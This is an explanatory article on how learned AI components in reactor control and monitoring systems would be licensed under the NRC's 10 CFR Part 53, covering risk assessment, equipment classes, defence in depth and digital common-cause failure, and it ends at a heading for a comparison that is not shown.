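# Licensing AI in Reactors under 10 CFR Part 53

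## What is Part 53, and where did it come from?

10 CFR Part 53 is a set of federal regulations for licensing commercial nuclear reactors in the United States. The name refers to Part 53 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, wrote it on instructions from Congress, and it took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 is optional, so a company that wants to build a reactor may still apply under either of the two older sets of rules, Part 50 and Part 52. The choice may matter a good deal to a company that wants to use artificial intelligence in the plant's control or monitoring systems.

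### The older rules

A company needs the NRC's permission to build a commercial reactor and to run one, and anyone who works the controls needs an NRC licence. Before licensing a plant, the Commission must find reasonable assurance that it will not endanger public health and safety. The current text of Part 53, eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), keeps that test.

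Part 50, which dates from 1956, requires a construction permit and then a separate operating licence before the plant starts up. Part 52, from 1989, folds the two into one combined licence. It also lets the NRC certify a standard design once, so that applicants don't have to justify it again at every site. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes both parts as largely tailored to the existing fleet of big light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. The developer of a gas-cooled or molten-salt reactor can use either part, but has to seek exemptions from requirements that don't fit the design. In 2012 the NRC acknowledged to Congress that, although its safety philosophy applied to every technology, its specific and prescriptive requirements clearly focused on the water-cooled fleet.

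### What the labels mean

The NRC describes Part 53 as risk-informed, performance-based and technology-inclusive. It had already defined the first two terms in a white paper attached to its *Staff Requirements* (1999). The paper breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

A deterministic analysis explicitly examines what can go wrong and what the consequences would be, but leaves likelihood to the judgment of whoever chose the accidents. For example, engineers might assume that the largest coolant pipe breaks, however rare that may be, and that one emergency pump fails to start, then show by calculation that the remaining equipment keeps the fuel cool.

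A risk-informed approach considers likelihood alongside engineering margins and defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection. If a risk study finds that a certain valve plays a part in almost no serious accident, the NRC can accept lighter requirements for that valve and focus elsewhere. Part 50's single-failure criterion addresses the loss of a component's safety function without explicitly considering how much that component matters to the plant's risk. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, the agency's guide to the rule, explains that Part 53 does not include this criterion. The term "risk-informed" is deliberately modest. In 1999 the Commission declined to endorse "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions rest solely on the numerical results of risk assessments, because those assessments are uncertain and may leave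 things out.

A performance-based rule sets a required result and lets the applicant choose how to achieve it. A prescriptive rule might require two diesel generators of a given size, while a performance-based one would require the plant to keep its fuel cool for some number of days without power from the grid. The NRC paper gives an example from inspection, in which the inspector checks whether the pump can do its job rather than whether the maintenance technician had the right training. A regulator can set performance targets without probabilities, using only deterministic analysis and past experience.

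The term "technology-inclusive" comes from the statute behind Part 53. The statute calls for evaluation methods flexible enough for a variety of reactor technologies. For example, a limit on the radiation dose at the site boundary works equally well for a water-cooled reactor and a molten-salt reactor, but a limit on damage to solid fuel means little for a reactor whose fuel is liquid.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

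Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) quantifies the answers to all three risk questions. The NRC first did this systematically for reactors in a 1975 study, WASH-1400. An analyst starts with an initiating event, something that upsets normal operation, and draws an event tree from it. At each fork, a safety system either works or fails. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes every path as ending in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

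A loss of offsite power, for example, occurs when a plant loses its supply from the grid. At some plants, these events account for most of the risk from internal causes, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024). The *Initiating Events Study* (2012) lists 24 of them in about 724 years of reactor operation between 1997 and 2004, which is roughly 0.033 a year, or one every thirty years at a given reactor. The figure is old, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) found a clear decline over 2013–2022, but it is adequate for the arithmetic here.

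Suppose the plant has two defences. Emergency diesel generators should start, and they fail to do so 1 time in 100. If they fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam should keep water moving over the fuel, and it fails 1 time in 20. (Both of these probabilities are invented.)

| What happens after the grid is lost | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start: safe | 0.033 × 0.99 | 0.033 |
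| Generators fail, pump works: safe | 0.033 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00031 |
| Generators and pump both fail: core damage | 0.033 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0000165 |

So this sequence damages the core about once in 60,000 years. A real PRA contains many sequences, and the analyst adds up the frequencies of all those that end in core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC's objective for that total is less than 1 in 10,000 a year, according to *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications*, a training course for the agency (Calley and Knudsen, 2016). More ambitious assessments also estimate the release of radioactivity and the harm it does to people and land.

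The frequencies also determine which class an accident falls into. In the industry method on which the NRC built Part 53, a sequence expected at least once in 100 years counts as anticipated, one expected between that and once in 10,000 years as unlikely, and anything rarer, down to once in 2 million years, as very unlikely. The table has one path in each class. The final rule keeps the classes but defines them in words instead of numbers.

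Multiplying the two failure probabilities is only correct if the failures are independent. Calley and Knudsen give the general rule that the chance of A and B both happening is the chance of A times the chance of B *given A*. Suppose the generators and the pump are each as reliable on their own as before, but share some weakness, such as a room that floods or a faulty controller of the same make, so that when the generators fail the pump fails half the time. The last line of the table becomes 0.033 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.000165 a year. That is ten times the earlier figure, and this single sequence now exceeds the objective for the whole plant.

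To estimate probabilities like the 0.01 and 0.05 above, analysts normally draw a second diagram, a fault tree, which breaks a system's failure down into failures of its parts. They then look for records of how often such parts fail. Calley and Knudsen acknowledge that data can be sparse and that some results depend heavily on assumptions. They also note that a PRA typically leaves out "errors of commission", where an operator does something wrong rather than failing to act, and that it typically describes the plant at one time unless somebody keeps it up to date. These problems are manageable for pumps and valves with decades of service, but they look more serious for software trained on data.

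### What a learned component is

In ordinary control software, engineers write the rules. For example, an engineer might write a rule that opens a relief valve when pressure passes a certain value. A reviewer can find that value in the code and ask why the engineer chose it.

A learned component is software, or a device, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, sometimes millions of them. Training runs the model on recorded examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A monitor for a coolant pump might learn in this way from years of vibration recordings, some of them from pumps whose bearings later failed. If it works, it will flag a bad bearing even though nobody wrote a rule describing what one sounds like.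 The drawback is that nobody can read such a rule from the trained model, because hardly any of its parameters means anything alone. A reviewer therefore has to judge the component mostly by how it behaves on test cases, and it is harder to judge how it will behave on cases unlike them.

Federal documents make much the same distinction. In its strategic plan for 2023–2027, the NRC described AI as a machine-based system that can "go beyond defined results and scenarios". A later NRC policy (2025) covers machine learning but excludes basic automation and "if this, then that" systems. That policy applies only to the agency's own use of AI, not to reactor owners. The definitions in Part 53 include neither AI nor software, so an applicant with a learned component has to work from general language about equipment and safety functions.

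Whether a model keeps learning in service also matters a great deal for licensing. A frozen model's parameters do not change while it is in service. The pump monitor's developers train it once and test it, and the plant runs exactly the version they tested. A model that keeps learning adjusts its parameters using new plant data, so test results from January may no longer apply by June. Freezing the model prevents this, but the plant around it can still change. As pumps wear, sensors drift, or operators load a new kind of fuel, the model receives readings that differ from those in its training data.

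### From the 2019 act to the 2026 rule

The NRC committed to wider use of PRA in 1995 and gave notice in 2006 that it was considering risk-informed requirements for reactors, but no new licensing framework followed. Meanwhile, nuclear utilities, with support from the Department of Energy, ran the Licensing Modernization Project, which produced a method for using a PRA to choose which accidents to analyse, classify equipment and judge defence in depth. In May 2020 the Commission accepted the method for non-light-water reactors under the existing rules. NRC's 2024 proposal, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, shows that Part 53 is largely an attempt to turn this method into regulation.

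Congress prompted Part 53 with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law on 14 January 2019 and gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to finish an optional, technology-inclusive framework. NRC staff submitted a rulemaking plan on 13 April 2020, and the Commission approved it that October. Before there was a formal proposal, the staff took the unusual step of releasing draft text in instalments, and by the end of August 2022 they had held 24 public meetings and received 126 letters.

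By 2022 the draft had split into two frameworks. Framework A centred on risk analysis, while Framework B largely reproduced the approach of Parts 50 and 52 without their assumptions about water cooling. In November 2022 the NRC's outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found Framework A viable and logical and Framework B newer and still evolving. It considered the whole package fit for public comment. The staff agreed in NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023) that the package was ready, and they sent both frameworks to the Commission on 1 March 2023.

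A year later, on 4 March 2024, the Commission approved Framework A with changes and struck out Framework B. Its memo, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2024), gives no reason. *NRC recommends doing away with advanced reactor licensing option that industry disliked* (Leone, 2024) reported that industry and some lawmakers had called Framework B too burdensome. Their criticism may well have influenced the commissioners, but it is not a documented motive. The commissioners kept the approach under consideration by ordering a paper on putting it instead in revised versions of Parts 50 and 52, a separate part of the regulations, or guidance under a less prescriptive rule. In the same memo, they kept numerical health goals out of Part 53 and told the staff to have each applicant propose its own measure of total plant risk. They also told the staff not to use the professional standards for PRA as a strict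 checklist.

The NRC formally proposed the rule at the end of October 2024 and later doubled the comment period to 120 days. It counted 152 submissions containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026). According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the changes that followed included broader language on alternatives to PRA, and an applicant may now use another systematic risk evaluation instead of PRA or alongside it. The Commission affirmed the final rule on 25 March 2026, during what K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a wholesale revision of NRC regulations under a presidential order. The agency published the rule on 30 March, and it took effect on 29 April, about twenty months before the deadline. An NRC official told reporters to expect design approvals in 18 months or less and application costs perhaps half of what they had been, but nobody had yet been through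 the process.

Orrick expects the rule to bring applicants both more flexibility and a heavier analytical burden, and for AI the two are hard to separate. A neural network has no obvious place in a rule that names particular equipment, while a rule that sets a required result might admit one without an exemption, but the applicant then has to prove the result. Part 53 requires a demonstration, by analysis, testing, operating experience or a combination, that each design feature the safety case relies on meets its performance criteria across the conditions it will face over the plant's life. The maker of a diesel generator can point to decades of recorded starts and failures, while the developer of a newly trained model has mainly its test results. The NRC conceded in 1999 that for some applications it may not be possible to set objective performance criteria, and that a performance-based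 approach is then not feasible. An applicant and the NRC would have to settle whether this applies to learned components in general, or only to some of them in some roles.

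## How does an applicant show under Part 53 that a plant is safe?

Under Part 53 an applicant builds its safety case from the top down. The applicant starts with limits on harm to the public, works out which functions keep the plant within those limits, and assigns the functions to equipment, people and operating programmes. It then sets performance criteria for each piece of equipment. The NRC describes this hierarchy in its March 2026 response to public comments. A learned component sits near the bottom of the hierarchy, as one possible way to perform a function. What the applicant must prove about the component depends mostly on how heavily the rest of the safety case relies on it.

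### The dose limit for design-basis accidents

The safety criteria in Part 53 contain one dose figure, 25 rem, in section 53.210. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and US rules limit a nuclear worker to 5 rem a year.) The figure applies to design-basis accidents, the hypothetical accidents that engineers use to set requirements for the plant's most important equipment. The licensee controls access to the land around the reactor, called the exclusion area. According to eCFR, a person at the edge of this area must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period after the radioactive release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone, for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

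One commenter called 25 rem far too high and proposed 10 rem. The Environmental Protection Agency recommends sheltering or evacuation at projected doses of 1 to 5 rem, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends a range of 2 to 10 rem for the public during an accident. The NRC kept 25 rem for consistency with its other regulations and described it as a design tool, not an acceptable dose. This answer is fair as long as the other criteria also constrain the design, but those criteria are much less definite.

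The company Hybrid Power Technologies objected instead that a dose limit with no frequency attached cannot establish risk. The NRC replied that it deliberately treats design-basis accidents deterministically and accounts for frequency in the criteria for all other events.

### A risk objective that the applicant proposes

Section 53.220 covers those other events. Part 53 uses the term "licensing-basis events" for all the unplanned event sequences that an applicant must analyse, from the expected to the very rare, including the design-basis accidents. For all of these except the design-basis accidents, the applicant has to show that equipment, staff and programmes are capable and reliable enough to cope. It also has to propose "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet "risk performance objectives" that the NRC finds acceptable. The rule does not specify the metrics or the objectives. A metric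 might be the yearly chance that a neighbour dies because of the plant, and the objective would be the highest value allowed.

The staff's earlier draft did include numbers, the quantitative health objectives that the NRC derived from a 1986 policy statement. Under these objectives, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risks of fatal accident and fatal cancer that people nearby already face. That is about 5 in 10 million a year for death soon after an accident and 2 in a million a year for death from cancer. The commissioners removed the objectives from the rule in 2024, but the NRC's explanation of the final rule still cites them as one acceptable approach. The 2024 change seems to have been the important one. Nuclear News reported that the final rule changed a proposal on health objectives, but the NRC's response to comments records no change to section 53.220 itself.

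Commenters disagreed about whether this was wise. One wanted the health objectives back in the rule, arguing that human health matters more than efficient licensing. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wanted the idea of a comprehensive metric moved into guidance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, considered such a metric important for assurance about the whole facility, but asked the NRC to accept qualitative measures as well as quantitative ones.

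Several critics predicted that the health objectives would become compulsory in practice. The existing metrics took years of research and several layers of approval, and a company can hardly repeat that within a single application. The NRC rejected the prediction but conceded that past efforts had been slow and expensive. The critics are probably right about the first applicants, since adopting a measure that the NRC already accepts is much easier than defending a new one. Core damage frequency is another possible measure, though not for reactors with liquid fuel.

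In August, the NRC released a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes approaches its staff would accept. The public had until 21 September to comment. The risk performance objectives are standards for judging the design and its analysis. K&L Gates notes that the NRC says they are not a real-time requirement, so operators do not have to treat them as a running limit, as they do with reactor pressure.

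### From safety functions to events

Under Section 53.230, the primary safety function of every plant is to limit the release of radioactive material. The applicant identifies the supporting functions for its own design, which might include controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and preventing dangerous chemical reactions. Equipment, human actions and programmes can all help perform these functions. The section doesn't require or rule out any particular kind of controller.

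The applicant then has to identify the events that could challenge those functions. Section 53.240 calls for combinations of equipment malfunctions, human errors, hazards inside the plant and external hazards such as floods. The NEI worried that this could mean every conceivable combination, and the NRC narrowed the text to "appropriate risk-informed" ones. New York's state energy research authority complained that leaving each applicant to identify its own events would make it harder for the public to understand the basis for a plant's licence. The NRC answered that each licence will set out the resulting requirements clearly.

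NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) recommends starting the search for licensing events with a blank sheet of paper instead of a predefined list. This advice suits learned components at least as well as it suits unfamiliar reactors. A standard list of accidents for a water-cooled reactor will include a pump that stops, but it is unlikely to include a trained model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence when sensor values form an unusual pattern.

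### Is a PRA still compulsory?

The 2024 proposal would have required every applicant to perform a PRA. Section 53.450(a) of the final rule accepts a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two (eCFR, *Design and Analysis Requirements*, 2026). Part 53 does not define a systematic risk evaluation (SRE), but it is roughly any other structured study of what could go wrong.

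Whichever method the applicant chooses must inform the choice of events and the classification of equipment, test whether the defence in depth is adequate, and cover every operating state in which radioactive material could escape. The NEI wanted to allow traditional methods for low-power and shutdown states. The NRC refused because studies of large water-cooled reactors have shown that the risk in those states can be greater than at full power. The applicant must update the analysis at least every five years.

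Many commenters opposed requiring a PRA. One called the requirement needlessly inflexible for reactors with a simple safety case, such as a small reactor that could release very little radioactive material in any accident. Hybrid Power Technologies argued that estimates of event likelihood and component failure are too imprecise to be a key part of regulation. Others relied on the law, including the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which pointed out that Congress had called for alternatives to PRA in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and that the commissioners' own instructions had allowed other qualitative or quantitative methods.

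Two commenters also cited Hermes, a reactor for which Kairos Power obtained a construction permit without a strict PRA. Hermes is a small test reactor, though, which weakens it as a precedent for a commercial plant.

The NRC agreed in part. It now allows SREs as a supplement to a full PRA, or possibly as an alternative to one. Some companies had hoped to use only a bounding analysis, in which engineers assume a worst-case release and show that even this would do little harm. The NRC accepts such calculations only as part of the case, because deliberately pessimistic assumptions hide which parts of the plant matter most. If an analyst assumes that all the fuel fails no matter what, for example, the result cannot show whether a cooling pump or its backup contributes more to safety. The agency added that designing a whole plant around one postulated event is not systematic engineering.

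Some commenters also objected to PRA itself. Romney Duffey, an individual commenter, wrote that event trees are static, cannot include every scenario and cannot be checked against data. The NRC replied that the required analysis includes simulations of how the plant responds, that engineering judgment remains important, and that Part 53 does not rely on a PRA alone. Another commenter, Tom Gurdziel, argued that new reactors have too little operating experience for a PRA to be of much use. The NRC answered that if people really did not understand what could malfunction, how often and with what consequences, that would rightly be a fundamental obstacle under any set of rules. The developer of a learned component would find it hard to get around this answer. An applicant who chooses an SRE may not have to put a doubtful failure probability into a fault tree, but a lack of understanding of how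 the component could fail would still be unacceptable.

PRA will probably remain the normal route for some time. The NRC says other SREs are still under development, and an applicant who uses one has to persuade the agency that it does everything section 53.450 requires. K&L Gates sees the larger change as a greater reliance on PRA, which mostly complements other analysis under Parts 50 and 52 but under Part 53 is central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security.

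Michael Ravnitzky, another commenter, proposed that every PRA should use a digital twin, a computer model of the plant continually updated with live data. The NRC acknowledged that the technology might have benefits but also declined to require it, because prescribing one means of monitoring a reactor would contradict the rule's performance-based nature.

### Requirements that a low probability cannot remove

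Alongside probabilistic analysis, Part 53 requires the applicant to analyse its design-basis accidents deterministically, following each from its start to a safe, stable state (section 53.450(f)). The applicant may rely only on safety-related equipment and on human actions that satisfy the rule's operating requirements, and must show conservatively that doses stay below 25 rem.

Suppose a plant has a learned controller that adjusts coolant flow and would almost certainly help in an accident. If the controller is not safety-related, the applicant gets no credit for it in this analysis, even if tests suggest that it works 999 times in 1,000, so the remaining equipment has to be enough on its own.

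An applicant that uses computer codes to predict the plant's physical behaviour must also qualify those codes for the range of conditions it applies them to. Duffey objected that nobody has enough data to do this for a first-of-a-kind reactor. The NRC replied that a code should not support a licence application if nobody can validate it over the necessary range. A trained model that replaced such a code to speed up the calculations would presumably have to meet the same requirement.

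Defence in depth is the other limit on probabilistic argument. Section 53.250(c) bars an applicant from relying exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", to handle the range of events other than design-basis accidents. A neural network therefore could not be the plant's only protection across that range, however good its test record. The same limit applies to a valve or an operator.

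The NRC left the word "exclusively" out of the proposed text, although its accompanying explanation included it. The NRC then added the word to the final rule. Part 50's single-failure criterion requires a safety system to keep working after the loss of any one component, but section 53.250(c) allows the failure of a single valve to disable a cooling system, provided that the applicant is not relying on that valve alone across the range of events.

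The NEI asked the NRC to delete the section, calling it prescriptive, and two other commenters argued that it demands extra layers even where an applicant has already dealt with the uncertainty. The NRC replied that Parts 50 and 52 achieve defence in depth through layers of specific technical requirements. Part 53 drops many of those, so without an explicit rule an applicant might propose measures that only prevent accidents or only limit their consequences. This reasoning seems sound to the extent that a PRA may be incomplete. If an analyst has missed a way for a system to fail, the calculated probability will be too low, and a second layer may still help.

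Another commenter wanted to extend the ban on exclusive reliance to design-basis accidents. The NRC declined because Part 53 uses those accidents more narrowly, mainly to identify safety-related equipment and determine what it must be able to do.

Section 53.250(b) also lists the uncertainties that defence in depth has to cover, including gaps in knowledge, the limits of models, and the reliability of equipment and staff. Uncertainty about how a trained model behaves in unfamiliar conditions seems to belong on that list. Extra layers of defence can compensate for some of it, but an applicant still has to show that the component meets its own performance criteria.

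### Three classes of equipment

Section 53.460(a) sorts all of a plant's equipment into three classes.

| Class | What puts equipment in it |
|---|---|
| Safety-related (SR) | The applicant relies on it to meet the 25 rem limits for design-basis accidents |
| Non-safety-related but safety-significant (NSRSS) | It is not SR, but the applicant relies on it for adequate defence in depth or for a risk-significant function |
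| Non-safety-significant | Everything else |

Equipment in the upper two classes needs special treatment, meaning measures beyond ordinary commercial practice, such as quality assurance, that give confidence it will work when needed. The requirements are stricter for SR equipment. The NEI feared that using the term "safety function" for all events, not just design-basis accidents, would gradually raise the demands on less important equipment to the level of those for SR equipment. The NRC replied that the rule grades its requirements by safety significance.

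A component's class depends on its job, whatever technology it uses. A trained model that suggests when to replace a bearing might be non-safety-significant, while the same kind of model would be SR if the applicant needed it to shut down the reactor in a design-basis accident. The NRC also lets the applicant decide which features to rely on to meet the 25 rem limits. An applicant that expects trouble proving that a learned component will work can therefore give the SR role to conventional equipment, if that equipment is good enough.

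### The industry's method

The rule leaves a lot for an applicant to work out, and the most developed method for doing so is in an industry guide called NEI 18-04. The guide came out of the Licensing Modernization Project. *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events* (Fleming, Wallace and Afzali, 2018) summarised the project's main elements while the work was still in progress. The NEI 18-04 method groups the event sequences in a PRA into families, estimates a yearly frequency and a dose for each family, and plots the results against a line called the frequency-consequence target. The dose is what a person at the edge of the exclusion area would receive in the 30 days after a release begins.

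| NEI 18-04 category | Closest Part 53 term | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Anticipated event sequence | 1 in 100 or more | 0.1 rem at once a year, rising to 1 rem at once in 10 years, then constant at 1 rem |
| Design-basis event | Unlikely event sequence | 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000 | Rises from 1 to 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Very unlikely event sequence | 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 2 million | Rises from 25 to 750 rem |

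A design-basis *event* in this table is easily confused with a design-basis *accident*. The event is a sequence from the PRA, with all the plant's equipment responding as expected. The applicant derives the accident from it by assuming that only SR equipment is available.

The target allows larger doses only as events become rarer. Its upper end, 750 rem, would probably kill a person who did not receive intensive treatment, but it applies to an event expected once in 2 million years. NEI 18-04 treats the line as a reference for judging safety margins, so a point below it does not by itself show that the design is acceptable. The applicant must also add up the risk from all the sequences and compare the total with limits that include the two health objectives. Without this step, a designer could make a plant look safer by dividing one large risk into many small ones.

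The applicant uses the same plot to classify equipment. It identifies the functions that keep design-basis events within the target and chooses SR equipment to perform them. It also chooses SR equipment for the functions that prevent rare sequences with doses above 25 rem from becoming frequent enough to count as design-basis events. Then it checks the design-basis accidents, assuming that only SR equipment is available. Other equipment goes into the middle class if it significantly affects risk or if defence in depth requires it.

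NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020, Regulatory Guide 1.233) endorses NEI 18-04 with clarifications but no significant exceptions. The endorsement covers applications under Parts 50 or 52 for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. The method has less formal but still strong support under Part 53. In its 2026 response to comments, the NRC names Regulatory Guide 1.233 as an available way to meet section 53.220. In its 2026 guide on identifying events, which covers Parts 50, 52 and 53, the NRC describes the method as acceptable for the same kinds of reactor.

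Part 53 does not require the method, and an applicant may propose other frequency boundaries. The developer of a water-cooled design could use the approach but would have to justify applying it to that design. An applicant who wants to avoid PRA would find the method harder to use, because it starts from PRA results. When the NEI asked for acceptable ways to show defence in depth without the method, the NRC said only that it would be useful to work on such approaches once they are developed.

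### One event sequence on the target

In the earlier loss-of-grid example, two defences both fail about 0.0000165 times a year. Suppose the reactor is gas-cooled, the defences are a main cooling system and a backup that fails 1 time in 20, and the resulting release would give a person at the site boundary 30 rem (another invented figure).

This is a beyond-design-basis event. The target consists of straight lines on logarithmic scales and is about 80 rem at this frequency, so the sequence's dose of 30 rem is below it. But 30 rem is above the 25 rem limit, so the applicant also has to keep the sequence rare. Without the backup, it would happen 0.00033 times a year, which would make it a design-basis event with a target of only about 11 rem. The applicant would probably classify the backup as SR, then analyse a design-basis accident in which the main system does nothing and the backup alone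 has to keep the dose under 25 rem. The main system might go into the middle class.

Now suppose the same trained model controls both systems, and its weaknesses make the backup fail half the time when the main system has failed. As in the earlier example, the shared weakness raises the frequency tenfold, to 0.000165 a year. The sequence becomes a design-basis event, the target falls to about 18 rem, and the 30 rem dose is well above it.

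The engineers may not know whether the right figure for the backup is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2. When the uncertainty in a frequency spans two categories, NEI 18-04 has the applicant evaluate the sequence in both. This sequence would pass in one and exceed the target in the other. Testing two copies of the model separately would not show which figure is right, because it would not measure how often they fail together.

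## Does Part 53 relax the older rules on digital controls?

In the last example, one trained model ran both a reactor's main cooling system and its backup, and the applicant learned of the danger from a frequency calculation. Parts 50 and 52 would have ruled out this arrangement before any calculation, because they explicitly require a plant to keep its protection equipment separate from its ordinary controls. The design requirements in Part 53 contain no such clause, so the applicant has to find the problem by analysis and then decide what to do about it.

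The text of Part 53 is looser than the older rules, but how much that matters in practice depends on the equipment's class. Most of the old requirements still apply to SR equipment, some as law and the rest through standards and policy. For NSRSS equipment, the middle class, Part 53 may require more than the older rules required of ordinary control software.

### Design criteria for protection systems

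A reactor's control system keeps temperature, pressure and power within their normal ranges. Its protection system detects readings outside set limits and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency equipment. Part 50 regulates the protection system much more heavily than the control system, mainly through the general design criteria in its Appendix A.

Criterion 21 requires high reliability and testability. No single failure may disable the protection function, so designers normally build several parallel channels, each with its own sensors and logic, and combine their outputs by vote. Operators must also be able to test the channels one at a time while the reactor runs. They could test a trained model this way by feeding it simulated readings and checking its output. The test would reveal a failed processor, but little about how the model responds to readings not included in the test.

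Criterion 22 requires the channels to be independent, so that natural hazards, maintenance and accident conditions do not disable them all at once. Designers must also use diversity, such as different operating principles, as far as practical. Four copies of one trained model would not be diverse, even if each had its own room and power supply.

Under Criterion 23, a protection system must fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state when it loses power, is disconnected or is exposed to extreme conditions such as fire. Many reactors hold their control rods up with electromagnets, so a power cut drops the rods into the core. A trained model that loses power can trigger the same drop. The criterion's examples do not include a computer that has power and runs normally but calculates the wrong answer. That problem matters most for learned components, and the older rules leave it to other requirements.

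The separation rule in Criterion 24 lets protection and control systems share some parts, but a failure in the control system must leave a complete protection system intact. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes an incident that shows why this is useful. On 10 May 1996, new settings went into the software that controlled the feedwater pumps at Browns Ferry Unit 2 in Alabama. The software restarted itself and set the demanded pump speed to zero for a few seconds. The plant's staff had not known that it would do this. The water level in the reactor fell, and the protection system shut the reactor down from full power.

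Engineers had written that software line by line, so hidden behaviour is not limited to learned components. The protection system still worked, so the incident ended in an automatic shutdown.

The general design criteria are minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the NRC has already licensed. For other types of reactor, Appendix A describes them as guidance, which the applicant uses to write principal design criteria for its own plant. A molten-salt reactor developer therefore already had some room to negotiate under Part 50, so Part 53 changes less for that developer than a comparison of the two texts suggests.

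### The standard that became law

Section 50.55a(h) is more rigid. It gives the force of law to IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), by incorporating it into the regulations. The standard covers everything from the sensor to the equipment that acts. Its requirements include the single-failure criterion, independence between channels, testing, resistance to harsh conditions and a way for operators to start protective actions by hand.

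The regulation specifies the 1991 edition of the IEEE standard, with a correction sheet from January 1995. The IEEE has revised the standard several times since, but the regulation will keep citing the 1991 edition until the NRC amends it. An applicant who wants to depart from that edition must ask the NRC to authorise an alternative, usually by showing that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety.

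Appendix B to Part 50 is also law. Its eighteen quality assurance criteria apply to design, purchasing, testing, maintenance and every other activity affecting safety-related functions. Several of them suit learned components reasonably well, because a developer can keep records of its training data, control changes to the model and investigate errors much as it would for other software.

Criterion III, on design control, is harder to apply to AI. People other than the original designers must be able to check the design. If they rely on testing instead of other checks, the tests must include a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. For a pump motor, those might be the hottest steam and lowest voltage it will ever face. For a model that reads two hundred sensors, engineers may not know which combination of readings is the most adverse.

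### Predictable software

The more specific expectations for software are in guidance. The standard IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers to those of IEEE 603, and the NRC endorses it with some exceptions in Regulatory Guide 1.152. An applicant may satisfy the law in a different way, but then has to persuade the staff that it is good enough.

One expectation is that safety software gives the same output for the same input within a known time. Muhlheim and colleagues call this determinism and list it among nine basic principles for instrumentation and control, along with redundancy, independence and simplicity. It is unrelated to the deterministic analysis of accidents. A frozen model can meet this narrow requirement rather well, though one that keeps learning may not. A simple neural network performs the same fixed calculations on every input, so engineers can make its output repeatable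 and put a firm limit on its running time.

A trained model is much harder to trace back to its specification than conventional safety software. Reviewers of conventional software check that each requirement leads to particular pieces of code and particular tests, and that no code lacks a requirement, but training does not produce these links. Muhlheim and colleagues report that SAE International, an engineering standards body, also found problems with tracing requirements and verifying data sets when it reviewed aerospace standards. The principle of simplicity is also hard to satisfy with a network that has millions of parameters.

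A frozen neural network can give the same wrong answer every time, and reviewers have lost their usual means of finding out why. This is a stronger objection than the common one that neural networks are "non-deterministic", which seems to me mostly wrong for frozen models.

### Digital common-cause failure

Redundant channels often run the same software, so one fault in it could disable all of them. The NRC has had a policy on such failures since 1993. The original version required applicants to assume that one occurred and examine each accident in the plant's safety analysis using realistic assumptions. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or another adequate function. This requirement applied even if good software made the failure unlikely.

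In May 2023 the Commission widened the policy in a memorandum to its staff, SRM-SECY-22-0076. An applicant may now use realistic accident analysis, a risk-informed approach or both. It may show that a common-cause failure is not risk-significant, or that the design adequately prevents the failure or limits its effects. The applicant can rely on measures other than diversity if it justifies them in proportion to the risk. The policy still calls for independent displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions, but an applicant can propose a comparably safe alternative.

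An applicant can use the risk-informed option without knowing how often its software fails. It can assume that the shared failure always happens and check whether the plant's risk stays low. In the earlier loss-of-grid example, every loss of the grid would then lead to core damage, about 0.033 times a year. That is more than 300 times the NRC's objective for the whole plant, which is less than 0.0001 a year. Reviewers would not consider that risk insignificant, so the designer would have to give one of the two systems a different kind of controller. Under the same assumption, the risk could stay low for a model that only makes small adjustments to coolant flow at a plant whose fuel cools itself without pumps.

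The policy binds the NRC's staff in reviewing applications, but it is not a regulation. The Commission also told the staff to make clear that the policy applies whichever licensing route an applicant chooses, which would include Part 53. Part 53 applicants should therefore expect the staff to ask about common-cause failure much as they would under Part 50. During the Part 53 rulemaking, Tom Gurdziel commented that the NRC's approach to digital common-cause failure had disappointed him. The NRC classified the comment as out of scope and noted that he had proposed no change to the rule.

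### The two regimes side by side

The comparison uses Part 50 without the changes that the NRC proposed in 2026.

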